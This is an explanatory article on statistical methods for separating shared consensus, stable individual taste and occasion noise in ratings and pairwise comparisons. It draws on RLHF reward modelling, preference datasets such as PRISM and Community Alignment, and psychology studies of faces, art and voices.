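# Separating consensus from individual preference in the labels of several judges

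## What a preference label from one of several judges contains

A preference label records one judge's opinion of an output, such as a score for an essay or a choice between two chatbot answers to the same question. The judge may be a person (usually called an annotator) or another AI model. Developers train language models on more of these labels than one person could supply, so the labels in a typical collection come from dozens or thousands of judges.

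When judges disagree, their labels alone don't show why. Two judges may want different things from a chatbot, they may want the same thing but use the scoring scale differently, or one may have clicked carelessly and would answer differently if asked again. Statistical methods are designed to separate these causes, so that an analyst can estimate what the judges have in common and what is particular to each, apart from the noise. All of these methods assume something about how a judge's opinion becomes a label.

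### Ratings, comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Most labels are either ratings, in which the judge places a single item on a scale, or comparisons, in which the judge picks the better of two items, or sometimes the best of several. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses a real comparison as its running example. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer.

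In principle, ratings hold more information than rankings. Ratings can be converted into a ranking, but not the reverse, and they also show how much better one item is than another. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) chose ratings for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* partly for these reasons. They acknowledge, however, that rating on a scale takes more thought than making a choice, which adds noise to each person's answers, and that one person's 70 is hard to compare with another's. They write that, in hindsight, it might have been smarter to have people rank the responses, or to collect both ratings and rankings.

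With comparisons the scale disappears, and the strength of a preference has to come from somewhere else. In the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, it comes from consistency: the more reliably a judge picks A over B, the larger the difference in value must be. The model gives each item a latent utility u, an unobserved number for how much the judge values it, and sets

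P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(A) − u(B)])).

The log-odds of choosing A equal the difference between the two utilities. If the difference is 0, the judge picks A 50% of the time. A difference of 1 raises this to about 73%, a difference of 2 to about 88%, and a difference of 3 to about 95%.

Adding 10 to every utility in the formula changes none of the probabilities. As Liu and colleagues point out, this means only differences in utility are identifiable, that is, uniquely determined by enough comparisons. The overall level stays unknown however many labels are collected. The unit of utility also has no meaning apart from the noise. One unit is the difference that multiplies the odds by e (about 2.7), so the labels of a careless judge and an indifferent judge can be indistinguishable.

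### One reward model for all the judges

The best-known use of these labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. Liu and colleagues describe three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers that people have written. They then collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, usually another language model with its final output layer replaced by one that returns a single number, the reward r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. Finally, they train the first model to produce responses with a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

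The second stage is Bradley–Terry with the rewards standing in for the utilities. For every comparison in the data, the formula gives a probability that the annotator would choose as he or she in fact did. Training adjusts the reward model to make the average of

log P(chosen over rejected)

as large as possible across all the comparisons. If the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, this amounts to ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two responses.

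That average does not record who made each choice. Ten thousand comparisons from one person count the same as ten from each of a thousand people. A model fitted to all labels as if they came from one judge is called a pooled model. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a paper on correcting reward models for individual raters, argues that such a model describes an average rater who matches no actual annotator. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, similarly object that a reward model's single output does not show which values a population shares and which its members differ on.

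If the judges want the same thing and differ only by chance, pooling more labels from more people averages out the differences. That assumption is probably close to true for the question about South Africa's president. It looks much less safe for an example that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses to motivate its data collection, in which a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, and collecting more labels will not remove that disagreement.

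### The basic equation

To allow for both situations at once, write the utility that judge k places on item i as

u(k, i) = c(i) + d(k, i).

The consensus component c(i) is the part of the utility of item i that is common to the panel, usually the panel's average. The individual component d(k, i) is judge k's stable departure from that consensus on item i. When c(i) is the average, these departures sum to zero across the judges. A religious judge might have a positive d for the consoling reply that mentions faith, and a d near zero for the name of a president.

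Nobody observes u(k, i) directly. If the labels are ratings, an analyst sees

rating = a(k) + b(k) × u(k, i) + noise,

where a(k) and b(k) describe the judge's rating habit. A generous judge has a high a(k), a severe one a low a(k), and b(k) is large for a judge who spreads scores widely over the scale. Suppose one judge scores two responses 90 and 80, and another scores the same two 60 and 30. The second is more severe. Perhaps the second judge also cares three times as much about the difference between the responses, or perhaps that judge just uses more of the scale. Two scores from each cannot settle it.

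If the labels are comparisons, the analyst sees choices, with

log-odds of choosing i over j = s(k) × [u(k, i) − u(k, j)].

The offset a(k) cancels because it affects the judge's scores for both items equally, but the judge's sensitivity s(k) remains. For a judge without departures, s(k) measures how sharply the choices follow the consensus ranking. At s(k) = 0, such a judge chooses each item with probability 1/2, and at a high value, the judge almost always chooses the item that the panel prefers. The formula has no separate noise term because it gives only the probability of a choice.

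Part of the noise, in either form of label, is occasion noise: variation in one judge's answers to the same question at different times. It is easy to mistake for individual preference. If someone departs from the consensus once, on one item, that single label fits a real difference in taste and a slip of the finger equally well. (Studies that ask the same judges again can estimate each source's share of the total variation; statisticians call these shares variance components.)

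Most methods in use fit a reduced version of this equation. Raj gives each rater a slope and an offset, applied to the score of one shared reward model. This captures the rating habit but omits the departure d(k, i), so any real difference in taste over particular responses ends up in the noise term. Eldagla and colleagues keep the departure. They describe each response by its position along a small set of directions and give each user a set of weights on those directions, made up of a population term plus a personal deviation. But their method has no separate sensitivity term, so a user who agrees with everyone else but chooses more consistently will also appear to have a deviation. It is useful to check first which terms a method omits, because the effects they represented are still in the data and will be absorbed by the remaining terms.

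To see how pooling affects the consensus, suppose the consensus gap between responses A and B is 0.5 in favour of A, and three judges, each with a sensitivity of 1, depart from that gap by +1, 0 and −1.

| Judge | Departure | Own gap | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Second | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Third | −1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

If each judge contributes the same large number of labels, A wins 60.6% of the time overall. A pooled model fits a single gap, and the gap that reproduces this figure is log(0.606 / 0.394) = 0.43. This is smaller than the average gap of 0.5 and matches none of the three judges' gaps. The judges' departures from the average cancel exactly in utilities but not in probabilities, because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends. Moving from a gap of 0.5 up to 1.5 raises the probability by about 0.20, while moving down to −0.5 lowers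 it by about 0.24.

The pooled gap of 0.43 puts the responses in the same order as the consensus gap of 0.5, but the difference between the two gaps grows as the judges disagree more. Departures of +3, 0 and −3 around the same consensus would reduce the pooled gap to 0.23. The size of the gap also matters in the last stage of RLHF, where training balances the reward against a penalty for drifting from the original model. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the original model's odds of producing A rather than B by exp(gap / τ), where τ is the weight on the penalty. With τ at 0.1, a gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 148, and a gap of 0.43 multiplies them by about 74.

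Unequal numbers of labels do more damage. If the third judge supplies half of all the labels and the other two a quarter each, the pooled gap drops to 0.20, although nobody's preferences have changed. Lopsided departures can even reverse the order. Let two judges prefer B by 1 and a third prefer A by 2.6. The average gap is then 0.2 in favour of A, yet across the three judges A wins only 49% of the time, and a pooled model ranks B first. (One could reply that B deserves to win, having two votes out of three. Whether an average of utilities is the right idea of consensus is a separate question from how to estimate it.)

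### Two datasets with judge identities

Fitting any version of the equation requires a record of who gave which label, and public preference data often lack one. Anthropic's widely used HH dataset of helpful and harmless responses has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the published data do not show which annotator made each choice. Two newer datasets do, and much of the empirical work on separating consensus from individual preference relies on them.

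For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people online in late 2023, born in 75 countries, and asked each to hold six conversations with language models. Participants wrote the prompts, saw up to four responses at a time, and scored every response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see. This produced 68,371 scores, an average of between 45 and 50 per person.

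For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues had 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose the best of four responses to each prompt. The annotators made 233,319 choices, with a median of 67 each. Some prompts came from the annotators and some from the researchers, and 2,582 of them were judged by at least ten people. The same paper reports a separate survey in which 3,000 people in each of the five countries picked one of four responses to each of 20 prompts. Some descriptions of the dataset, including that of Eldagla and colleagues, give the survey's 15,000 participants as the dataset's own.

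PRISM and Community Alignment differ in how often several people judge the same response, which their totals don't show. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so nearly every response has exactly one judge, and a low score could reflect a bad response or an unusual person. A few prompts overlapped by accident. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?", and in clusters like this one Kirk and colleagues found that people still differed in which responses they preferred. Community Alignment deliberately collects judgments of the same responses from several people. A model also wrote most of each set of responses together, with an instruction to represent diverse values, because choices among responses that are all alike can't show how one person's preferences depart from the consensus.

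### Two uses of the split

One reason to separate the components is to better estimate c(i), what the panel shares. A developer who will release a single model to everybody needs one target. In the example above, that developer would want to recover the gap of 0.5, not an estimate that falls to 0.20 because one judge supplied more of the labels. Such an imbalance can happen in practice, since the median annotator in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. For this purpose, the analyst models the departures and the rating habits to remove them.

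The other reason is to predict what one person wants, which means estimating the whole of u(k, i). Kirk and colleagues offer some evidence that a single target serves many people poorly. Among their American participants, the most popular of the 21 models would be a person's first choice only 45% of the time when compared with three others picked at random. Chance alone would give 25%, so there is some consensus. Some of the remaining 55% must be noise or cases where a generally good model gave a poor answer, and the figure alone doesn't show how much is stable personal taste. A personalised system can gain only from that stable taste, which it has to estimate from the few dozen labels each person gave.

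## Splitting repeated ratings into shared taste, individual taste and noise

Most responses in PRISM have one judge, who scored them once, so the data cannot separate unusual taste from carelessness. Some psychologists who study beauty solved the same problem with ratings of faces by having every judge rate the whole set, then rate it again later. Agreement between different judges then measures their shared taste, while agreement between one judge's two sets of ratings measures all stable taste, both shared and individual.

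### The model

The analysis treats each rating as a sum of five terms:

rating = mean + item effect + judge effect + item-by-judge interaction + residual.

The mean is the average of all the ratings. The item effect is the difference between the panel's average for an item and that overall mean, and corresponds to the consensus component c(i). The judge effect is the difference between a judge's average and the overall mean, and corresponds to the offset a(k) for generosity or severity. The interaction is the individual component d(k, i), which is what is stable in a judge's rating of an item after allowing for the item and the judge's general level. The residual is whatever changes when the same judge rates the same item again, which is mostly occasion noise.

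*Once More* (Hönekopp, 2006) introduced this analysis to research on facial attractiveness and explains the terms with three faces. Peter, Paul and Mary receive average ratings of 3, 4 and 5 from a panel. Jessica rates them 1, 2 and 3 every time. Her judge effect is −2, and she has no interactions because she ranks and spaces the faces exactly as the panel does. Anne rates them 3, 4 and 7 every time. Her average is 4.67 against the panel's 4, so her judge effect is +0.67, and her interactions are −0.67 for Peter, −0.67 for Paul and +1.33 for Mary. Her interactions for Peter and Paul are negative even though her ratings match the panel's, because the model measures individual taste against the judge's own level, and those two scores are slightly low by her standards.

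### Estimating the variances

An analyst needs only the variances of the effects (the variance components) to find out how much of the ratings is shared. For example, 10 judges might each rate 50 items twice, with variance components of 0.40 for items, 0.10 for judges, 0.30 for the interaction and 0.20 for the residual.

The traditional method is analysis of variance, which computes a mean square for each term to measure how much the corresponding averages differ. An item's average over 10 judges and two sessions still contains some of those judges' individual tastes and some noise, so the item averages would differ a little even without any consensus. The theory gives the expected amount that individual taste and noise add to these differences.

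| Mean square | Expected value | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Items | residual + 2 × interaction + 20 × item | 8.80 |
| Judges | residual + 2 × interaction + 100 × judge | 10.80 |
| Interaction | residual + 2 × interaction | 0.80 |
| Residual | residual | 0.20 |

Each multiplier is the number of ratings averaged, which is 2 for one judge's ratings of one item, 20 for an item and 100 for a judge. Solving the table from the bottom up gives a residual variance of 0.20, an interaction variance of (0.80 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.30, an item variance of (8.80 − 0.80) / 20 = 0.40 and a judge variance of (10.80 − 0.80) / 100 = 0.10.

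Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) is now the usual method. It assumes that the effects come from normal distributions and finds the variances that make the observed ratings most probable, with a correction for having estimated the mean from the same data. REML can handle missing ratings and keeps every variance at zero or above, whereas subtracting mean squares can produce a negative variance when an effect is small. With complete data, the choice between the two methods hardly matters. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) tried both in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* and got nearly the same variances.

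If the 10 judges had rated everything only once, the table would have no bottom row. The interaction mean square would then estimate the interaction variance plus the residual variance, 0.50 in total, and the data would fit any division of that total equally well. It could all be individual taste, or the judges could have identical tastes and answer unreliably. Adding judges or items would make the estimate of the total more precise but would not help divide it. One session is enough to estimate the item variance, because independent noise does not make two judges agree.

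Even with two sessions, the estimates can be rough. With 50 items, the standard error of the item variance is about 0.09, so an estimate might easily come out at 0.31 or 0.49. Adding judges barely reduces this error, because it depends mainly on the number of items. The error in the judge variance depends mainly on the number of judges, and with 10 judges it is about 0.05 on a value of 0.10.

### The beholder indices

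Hönekopp condensed the components into one number, the beholder index (after the saying that beauty is in the eye of the beholder). It is the individual share of the stable variance, with the residual left out:

bi1 = interaction / (interaction + item)

bi2 = (interaction + judge) / (interaction + judge + item)

In the example, bi1 is 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43 and bi2 is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50. The only difference is that bi2 counts the judge effect as taste and bi1 does not. Jessica's low scores might reflect only how she uses the scale, in which case the judge effect should be left out, as in bi1. Or she may really find all three men less attractive. Hönekopp points out that this could affect her behavior. Both women rank Paul above Peter, but Anne might go on a date with Paul while Jessica might prefer to stay at home with a book. He concludes that there is no definite answer, suspects that the right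 value lies between the two indices, and reports his results using both.

Neither index allows for judges who use more or less of the scale. The model has no counterpart to the factor b(k) in the basic equation, so a judge who spreads scores more widely than the others will appear to have individual tastes. Suppose all the judges have the same taste, but their b(k) varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. With an item variance of 0.40, this alone creates an interaction variance of 0.09 × 0.40 = 0.036, and bi1 comes out at 0.08 instead of 0. The effect is modest here, but it grows with the square of the standard deviation. (An analyst can rescale each judge's ratings first, which has problems of its own.)

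### Agreement between two judges, and the reliability of an average

The same variances predict the correlations that studies usually report. The judge effect is constant within one judge's ratings from one session, so it drops out and leaves a variance of 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.90. Two judges share only the item effects, so their ratings correlate at 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44. One judge's two sessions share the item effects and the interactions, so they correlate at 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78. Dividing the first correlation by the second gives 0.57, the part of the stable variance that judges share, and subtracting this from 1 gives bi1 again.

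A correlation of 0.44 between judges is therefore hard to interpret without the retest correlation. Hönekopp imagines an experiment in which the correlation is 0.40 both between two judges and between one judge's two sessions. The judges agree with each other as well as they agree with themselves, so all the stable variance is shared despite the low correlation.

Many researchers instead quoted Cronbach's alpha, which measures the reliability of the panel's average: the correlation to expect between these averages and those of another panel of the same size. In the example, the average of 3 judges has a reliability of

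0.40 / (0.40 + 0.50 / 3) = 0.71,

and the average of 10 judges has a reliability of 0.89. The judges agree no better in the panel of 10. Averaging over more of them simply cancels more of their individual tastes along with the noise. Hönekopp calculates that 80 judges who correlate with each other at only 0.10 still produce an alpha of 0.90, and he argues that experts had mistaken such values for evidence that people largely share one taste in faces.

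Squaring the correlations causes a different error. r² is the share of variance explained when one variable is used to predict another. When two ratings consist of a common part and unrelated remainders, r itself is the share of the variance that is common, as the calculation above shows. Brielmann and Pelli (2019), in *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, use squared correlations for ratings of how beautiful people found photographs of everyday scenes, people, animals and objects. They attribute 19% of the variance to shared taste, 58% to personal taste and 23% to unrepeatable variation, and conclude that personal taste contributes three times as much as shared taste. Their judges correlated with each other at about 0.40 on average, and the typical correlation between one judge's repeated ratings was about 0.88. Without the squaring, those figures imply roughly 40% shared, 48% personal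 and 12% unrepeatable, so personal taste contributes only slightly more than shared taste.

### Artworks and faces

Leder and colleagues used the repeated design to compare abstract paintings with faces. They recruited 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, and showed them 100 paintings and 100 photographs of men. In each block, the women first saw all the pictures briefly to settle on how to use the scale, then rated them from 1 to 7. They repeated the procedure a week later. About half the women were told to follow their own taste, and the others were told to rate the pictures as people in general would.

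| Component | Artworks, own taste | Artworks, others' taste | Faces, own taste | Faces, others' taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.460 | 0.453 | 1.179 | 1.432 |
| Judge | 0.380 | 0.273 | 0.260 | 0.173 |
| Interaction | 1.342 | 0.967 | 0.677 | 0.543 |
| Residual | 0.653 | 0.789 | 0.480 | 0.553 |
| bi1 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| bi2 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

The published indices follow from the formulas. For women rating faces by their own taste, bi1 is 0.677 / (0.677 + 1.179) = 0.36 and bi2 is 0.937 / 2.116 = 0.44. The other three columns check in the same way. (The model also had terms for the session, all small.)

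Individual taste makes up about three quarters of the stable variance for abstract art and well under half for faces. The women agreed little about the paintings, but each was fairly consistent in her own ratings, which correlated at 0.71 across the week, against 0.80 for the faces. Alpha for the paintings was 0.92 even though two women's ratings correlated at only about 0.2, so a reader who saw only alpha would wrongly conclude that people agree about abstract art.

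The columns for others' taste matter to anyone who collects labels, because annotators are often told to judge on behalf of users in general. For faces, this instruction raised the item variance and lowered the interaction, as expected if people know what others find attractive. The panel's average ratings under the two instructions correlated at 0.98. For paintings, the interaction also fell, but the item variance did not rise and the residual grew. The women's ratings therefore reflected less individual taste but no more shared taste. Their averages under the two instructions correlated at just 0.64, which is too low for unreliable averages to explain. People seem able to report a consensus only where they know of one.

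Leder and colleagues gave no standard errors or significance tests for these indices because, they argued, variance estimates are too skewed for an ordinary standard error to describe. The gap between 0.74 and 0.36 is still large enough to take seriously, but the smaller differences between the two instructions are less certain.

### Traits in faces, and voices

For faces, the split depends a good deal on the trait being rated. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, had 60 students rate 200 photographs, with 10 students per trait and one trait per student. Half the photographs showed celebrities the students were likely to know. Based on bi1, the shared part of the stable variance for unfamiliar faces was 82% for age, 79% for gender (rated from very feminine to very masculine), 69% for attractiveness, 59% for trustworthiness and 45% for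 dominance.

The researchers also had students rate how much the person in the photograph looked like their own mother or father, a trait on which nobody should agree. The shared part fell to 18%. The remaining agreement may reflect something the students' parents had in common, or the imprecision of a panel of 10. The results for celebrities point to imprecision, since the shared part was lower for trustworthiness (45% instead of 59%) but higher for dominance (56% instead of 45%). Kramer and colleagues see no clear effect of familiarity in these differences, so gaps of 10 or 15 points between traits probably deserve caution as well.

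Their correlations also allow a check on the scale-width problem. For dominance, ratings by two different students correlated at 0.37 and two ratings by the same student at 0.62. Dividing the first by the second gives a shared part of 60% instead of 45%. For gender, the same division gives 91% instead of 79%. How widely a judge spreads the scores affects the variance components but not the correlation, so part of the individual taste measured by bi1 here may be differences in scale use.

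Kramer and colleagues collected both sets of ratings in one sitting, with at most a short break, and did not warn the students that a second round was coming. With such a short gap, judges may remember their first answers and repeat them, including the noise. If the judges in the running example copied their earlier score for a quarter of the items, a quarter of the residual variance would look stable. The interaction would come out at 0.35 instead of 0.30, and bi1 at 0.47 instead of 0.43. After a week, judges remember less, but some may really have changed their minds, and that change then counts as noise. Individual taste is included in the interaction only if it lasts through the gap between sessions.

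Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, also had people repeat their ratings within one sitting, with a much larger group of 993. In their first experiment, German speakers rated 84 voices saying "Guten Morgen", or 84 faces, on one of eight characteristics, with about 30 people per characteristic. Shared taste clearly exceeded individual taste for gender, age and health, which are more or less audible in a voice. The two were about equal for attractiveness, dominance, competence, trustworthiness and friendliness. The researchers computed confidence intervals by simulation, so these comparisons have firmer support than most in this literature. In both experiments, the residual was larger for voices than for faces on nearly every characteristic, meaning that people rated voices less consistently.

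Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, found that individual taste outweighed shared taste for every style of voice they tested, sung or spoken. They recorded 22 trained singers performing three melodies as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and speaking the words as if to adults and as if to a baby. Sixty-two listeners in Frankfurt rated how much they liked each of the 330 recordings, and rated them again within two weeks. The index bi1 was 0.59 for speech to a baby, 0.61 for lullabies and opera, 0.74 for pop and 0.75 for speech to adults. The listeners were fairly unreliable, as their retest correlations averaged 0.49 and ranged from −0.13 to 0.78. A few listeners had hardly any stable preferences for the index to describe, which an average over all of them can hide.

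Including the judge effect raises the index for opera from 0.61 to 0.89, which implies that the variance between listeners' general levels was six or seven times the variance between recordings. Some of this could come from differences in how listeners use the scale, but half of them said they liked opera and about a quarter said they disliked it. Someone who dislikes opera will presumably give every aria a low score. That is a real preference, but bi1 excludes it because the analysis covers one style at a time. Had Bruder and colleagues analysed opera and pop together, the same dislike would have appeared as an interaction, since that listener would rate the arias low and the pop songs normally. Whether a taste appears as a judge effect or as an interaction therefore depends on which items are in the set.

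### How the choice of items changes the split

The item variance also depends on the set of items, because it measures how much the panel's consensus values differ across them. This means bi1 can change even when the judges' tastes stay the same. In the running example, suppose an experimenter leaves out the best and worst items, so that the spread of the consensus values halves. The item variance drops from 0.40 to 0.10, and if the interaction variance stays at 0.30, bi1 rises from 0.43 to 0.75. If the experimenter instead doubles the spread, the item variance rises to 1.60 and bi1 drops to 0.16.

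Something close to this happened in Lavan and Sutherland's second experiment, which used clips of minor celebrities aged roughly from their 20s to their 40s, whereas the first had covered the 20s to the 60s. The shared part of the ratings of age and health fell for both voices and faces. Kramer and colleagues suggest the same explanation for why bi1 for attractiveness was 0.31 with their photographs of people aged about 20 to 70, but 0.49 in Hönekopp's first experiment, which used faces aged 16 to 37. Student judges tend to agree that older faces are less attractive, so including older faces increases agreement.

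The effect may be large for trustworthiness. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov, 2022) mentions an experiment with 120 faces with neutral expressions, in which shared taste accounted for less than 4% of the reliable variance in trustworthiness. Shared taste accounted for about half in Kramer and colleagues' photographs, where some people smiled. People tend to trust a smile, so a set without smiles removes one thing they would have agreed about. The studies also differ in other ways, including whether the judge effect counts in the total.

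However, added variety favours the consensus only when it concerns something the judges agree about. Hönekopp expected the beholder index to rise when faces differ in ways unrelated to their average rating, because judges then have more features on which their tastes can differ. For instance, if judges tend to prefer faces of their own ethnic group, using ethnically mixed faces and judges will increase the interaction but barely change the averages. Lavan and Sutherland's voices may be an example. Their second experiment replaced the uniform greeting with short, natural remarks that differed from speaker to speaker, and the individual part grew for every characteristic.

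*Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (Albohn, Martinez and Todorov, 2024) directly studied the effect of the diversity of the faces. According to the abstract of an earlier version, more diverse faces increased the shared variance, and yes-or-no answers produced more shared variance than ratings on a scale with several points. The published abstract no longer lists the response format among the conditions, so the second result is best treated as provisional.

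A beholder index therefore describes both a panel and a set of items, so saying that taste is 40% individual is incomplete without specifying both. With chatbot responses, too, the same annotators would probably show a strong consensus on a set that mixes fluent answers with broken ones, and a much weaker one on a set of equally competent answers in different styles.

### Generalizability theory and the vocabulary of noise

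Variance components come from a framework called generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach, also known for Cronbach's alpha, developed with colleagues in the 1960s and 1970s. The theory assumes that the judges and occasions in a study could usually be replaced by others that would have done as well. A researcher first estimates how much each source contributes to the variance, then uses the estimates to work out how reliable some other design would be.

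In the example, suppose the budget covers 20 ratings of each item. If 10 judges rate everything twice, the panel's average has a reliability of 0.91. If 20 judges rate everything once, it has a reliability of 0.94, because new judges average out individual tastes as well as noise. Once the components are known, adding judges is therefore a better way to learn the consensus than repeating ratings. Repeated ratings are still needed to get a more reliable measure of what one judge wants. A single session captures that judge's stable view of the items with a reliability of 0.78, two sessions with 0.88 and four with 0.93.

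When each item has different judges, as in PRISM, severe judges lower the scores of the items they happen to rate, so the variance between judges adds to the error. The reliability of an average of 3 judges drops from 0.71 to 0.67, and that of an average of 10 from 0.89 to 0.87. The loss would be far greater for ratings like those of the opera recordings, where some listeners gave much higher ratings overall than others.

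Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made a similar decomposition popular in their book *Noise* (2021), with different names.

| Component | Variance in the example | Name in *Noise* |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.40 | Not noise: real differences between cases |
| Judge | 0.10 | Level noise |
| Interaction | 0.30 | Stable pattern noise |
| Residual | 0.20 | Occasion noise |

They call the total of the last three "system noise", and its variance here is 0.60. Their broader sense of pattern noise includes occasion noise, because a study cannot separate the two if each judge sees each case only once.

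The name for stable disagreement between judges depends on the subject. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call it noise. They write about decisions such as prison sentences and insurance premiums, where an organisation wants the same answer whoever handles the case, so stable disagreement is as unwelcome as carelessness. Hönekopp calls the same interaction between judge and item private taste, and wants researchers to explain it rather than dismiss it as random. The calculation is the same under either name. Noise seems a fair word for disagreement about whether a chatbot gave the right date, but it would be misleading for disagreement about whether a reply was comforting.

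### Why the judge effect disappears from comparisons

The judge effect cancels in a comparison, like the offset a(k) in the basic equation, and so does the mean. For the two ratings the judge would have given, this leaves:

difference = difference in item effects + difference in interactions + difference in residuals.

For two items picked at random, the variance of each remaining difference is twice the corresponding variance component, which gives 0.80 for the item effects, 0.60 for the interactions and 0.40 for the residuals. The individual share of the stable variance is 0.60 / 1.40 = 0.43, which is bi1. bi2 cannot be estimated from comparisons, however many are collected.

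Comparison data settle the argument about the judge effect only by leaving out the evidence. A listener who dislikes all opera and one who loves it may make identical choices between arias, and a reward model trained on those choices will not distinguish between them. A choice between an aria and something else is needed to reveal the difference.

The components also predict how often choices will match, if the effects are normally distributed and judges pick whichever item they would have rated higher at that moment. In the example, two judges shown a random pair of items would pick the same one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One judge asked on two occasions would make the same choice about 78% of the time. Removing all the noise would raise agreement between two judges to only about 69%.

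## What data are needed to tell individual preference from noise

Suppose a large panel of judges compares responses A and B, and 70% of the votes go to A. The split could come entirely from chance, if every judge chooses A with probability 0.7, or entirely from stable differences between people, if 70% of the judges always choose A and 30% never do. Only in the second case is there a minority that a personalised system could serve better.

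### The variance of a vote

Score a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as 0. Let p(k) be the probability that judge k chooses A, and p the average of these probabilities over the panel. The law of total variance then gives

p(1 − p) = average of p(k)[1 − p(k)] + variance of p(k).

The left side is the variance of a vote from a randomly chosen judge. The first term on the right is the average variance within a judge, which is noise, and the second is the variance between judges. With p at 0.7, the left side is 0.21 for both panels. In the uniform panel, p(k) is 0.7 for every judge, so all 0.21 is noise. In the divided panel, p(k) is either 1 or 0, so no judge's vote varies and all the variance is between judges, at 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

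Real panels presumably fall in between. In the mixed panel below, 75% of the judges choose A nine times in ten, and the other 25% choose it one time in ten.

| Panel | Variance within judges | Variance between judges | Agreement of two judges | Agreement of one judge asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.21 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Mixed | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Divided | 0 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

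Two different judges both choose A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both choose B with probability 0.09, so they agree 58% of the time in every panel. If each judge votes once and anonymously, the number of votes for A in a thousand will be about 700 and will have the same distribution in every panel, so even a million votes could not tell the panels apart. A pooled Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 to all three panels.

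Some of the variance between judges may reflect differences in sensitivity and not in taste.

### Asking the same judge again

The panels do differ in how often a judge repeats an earlier choice, and this is enough to recover the split:

variance between judges = (agreement of one judge asked twice − agreement of two judges) / 2.

For the mixed panel, this gives (0.82 − 0.58) / 2 = 0.12. This calculation for choices corresponds to the repeated ratings of faces and paintings.

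A few labels are enough to tell the extremes apart. If ten judges each answered twice, the chance that all ten would repeat their first answer is 0.4% in the uniform panel and 100% in the divided panel. Measuring an intermediate split takes more labels. Asking 100 judges from the mixed panel twice would estimate the variance within judges, 0.09, with a standard error of about 0.02.

A developer rarely cares this much about a single pair, and can instead spread the repeats over a whole dataset. If judges agreed with themselves at a similar rate, repeating one question on each of 500 pairs would estimate the average variance within judges with a standard error of about 0.01. These repeats would have made Community Alignment about 0.2% larger.

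Such a sample shows how much of the disagreement is stable, but identifying which judges hold the minority view requires repeated labels from each judge. In the mixed panel, a judge who chooses B once has a 75% chance of belonging to the minority. Choosing B a second time raises this to 96%.

The calculation assumes that the two answers are independent draws from the same p(k), so memory and changes of mind distort it just as they distort repeated ratings. A careless judge who always clicks on the left-hand response will look perfectly consistent if the responses stay in the same places. Swapping them the second time exposes the habit, because the judge will then contradict the first answer every time.

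Other habits persist when the responses are swapped. For example, a judge who always picks the longer response without reading either one will pick it again. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows more generally that comparison probabilities alone cannot separate the value of the responses from the judge's attention and default choices. For any assumed values, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly. Repeating a question therefore separates stable from unstable behaviour, but showing that the stable behaviour is a preference requires other evidence.

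### Following judges across many pairs

The alternative is to ask each judge each question only once, record who gave each answer, and compare the judges' totals. Suppose each judge compares 20 pairs, and 70% of the votes on every pair go to the longer response. If every judge has the same 70% chance of choosing the longer response on each pair, the judges' totals will average 14, with a standard deviation of about 2. If instead 70% of the judges always prefer the longer response and 30% never do, every total will be either 20 or 0.

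This works because the same taste governs all 20 choices. Now suppose every judge has a firm opinion on every pair, but a different, unrelated 30% of the panel forms the minority each time. The totals will again average 14 with a standard deviation of about 2, as in the uniform panel. An analyst would attribute all the disagreement to noise, although every judge would repeat every choice if asked.

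The covariance between a judge's votes on two pairs equals the covariance between the judge's underlying probabilities, because the noise in separate answers is independent. If the panel is divided on both pairs and the two divisions correlate at 0.5, this covariance is 0.105, half of the true variance between judges. Knowing which judge cast each vote therefore allows us to recover only the part of individual preference that carries over from one pair to another.

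A model is needed to specify what carries over from one pair of responses to another. It can link pairs through features of the text, such as length, or through responses that appear in more than one pair. For example, a judge who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. A judge who flipped a coin for each of the three pairs would be inconsistent 25% of the time, while a judge with fixed utilities and no noise never would be. Models that infer shared dimensions of taste from the votes need further constraints to separate consensus from individual departures.

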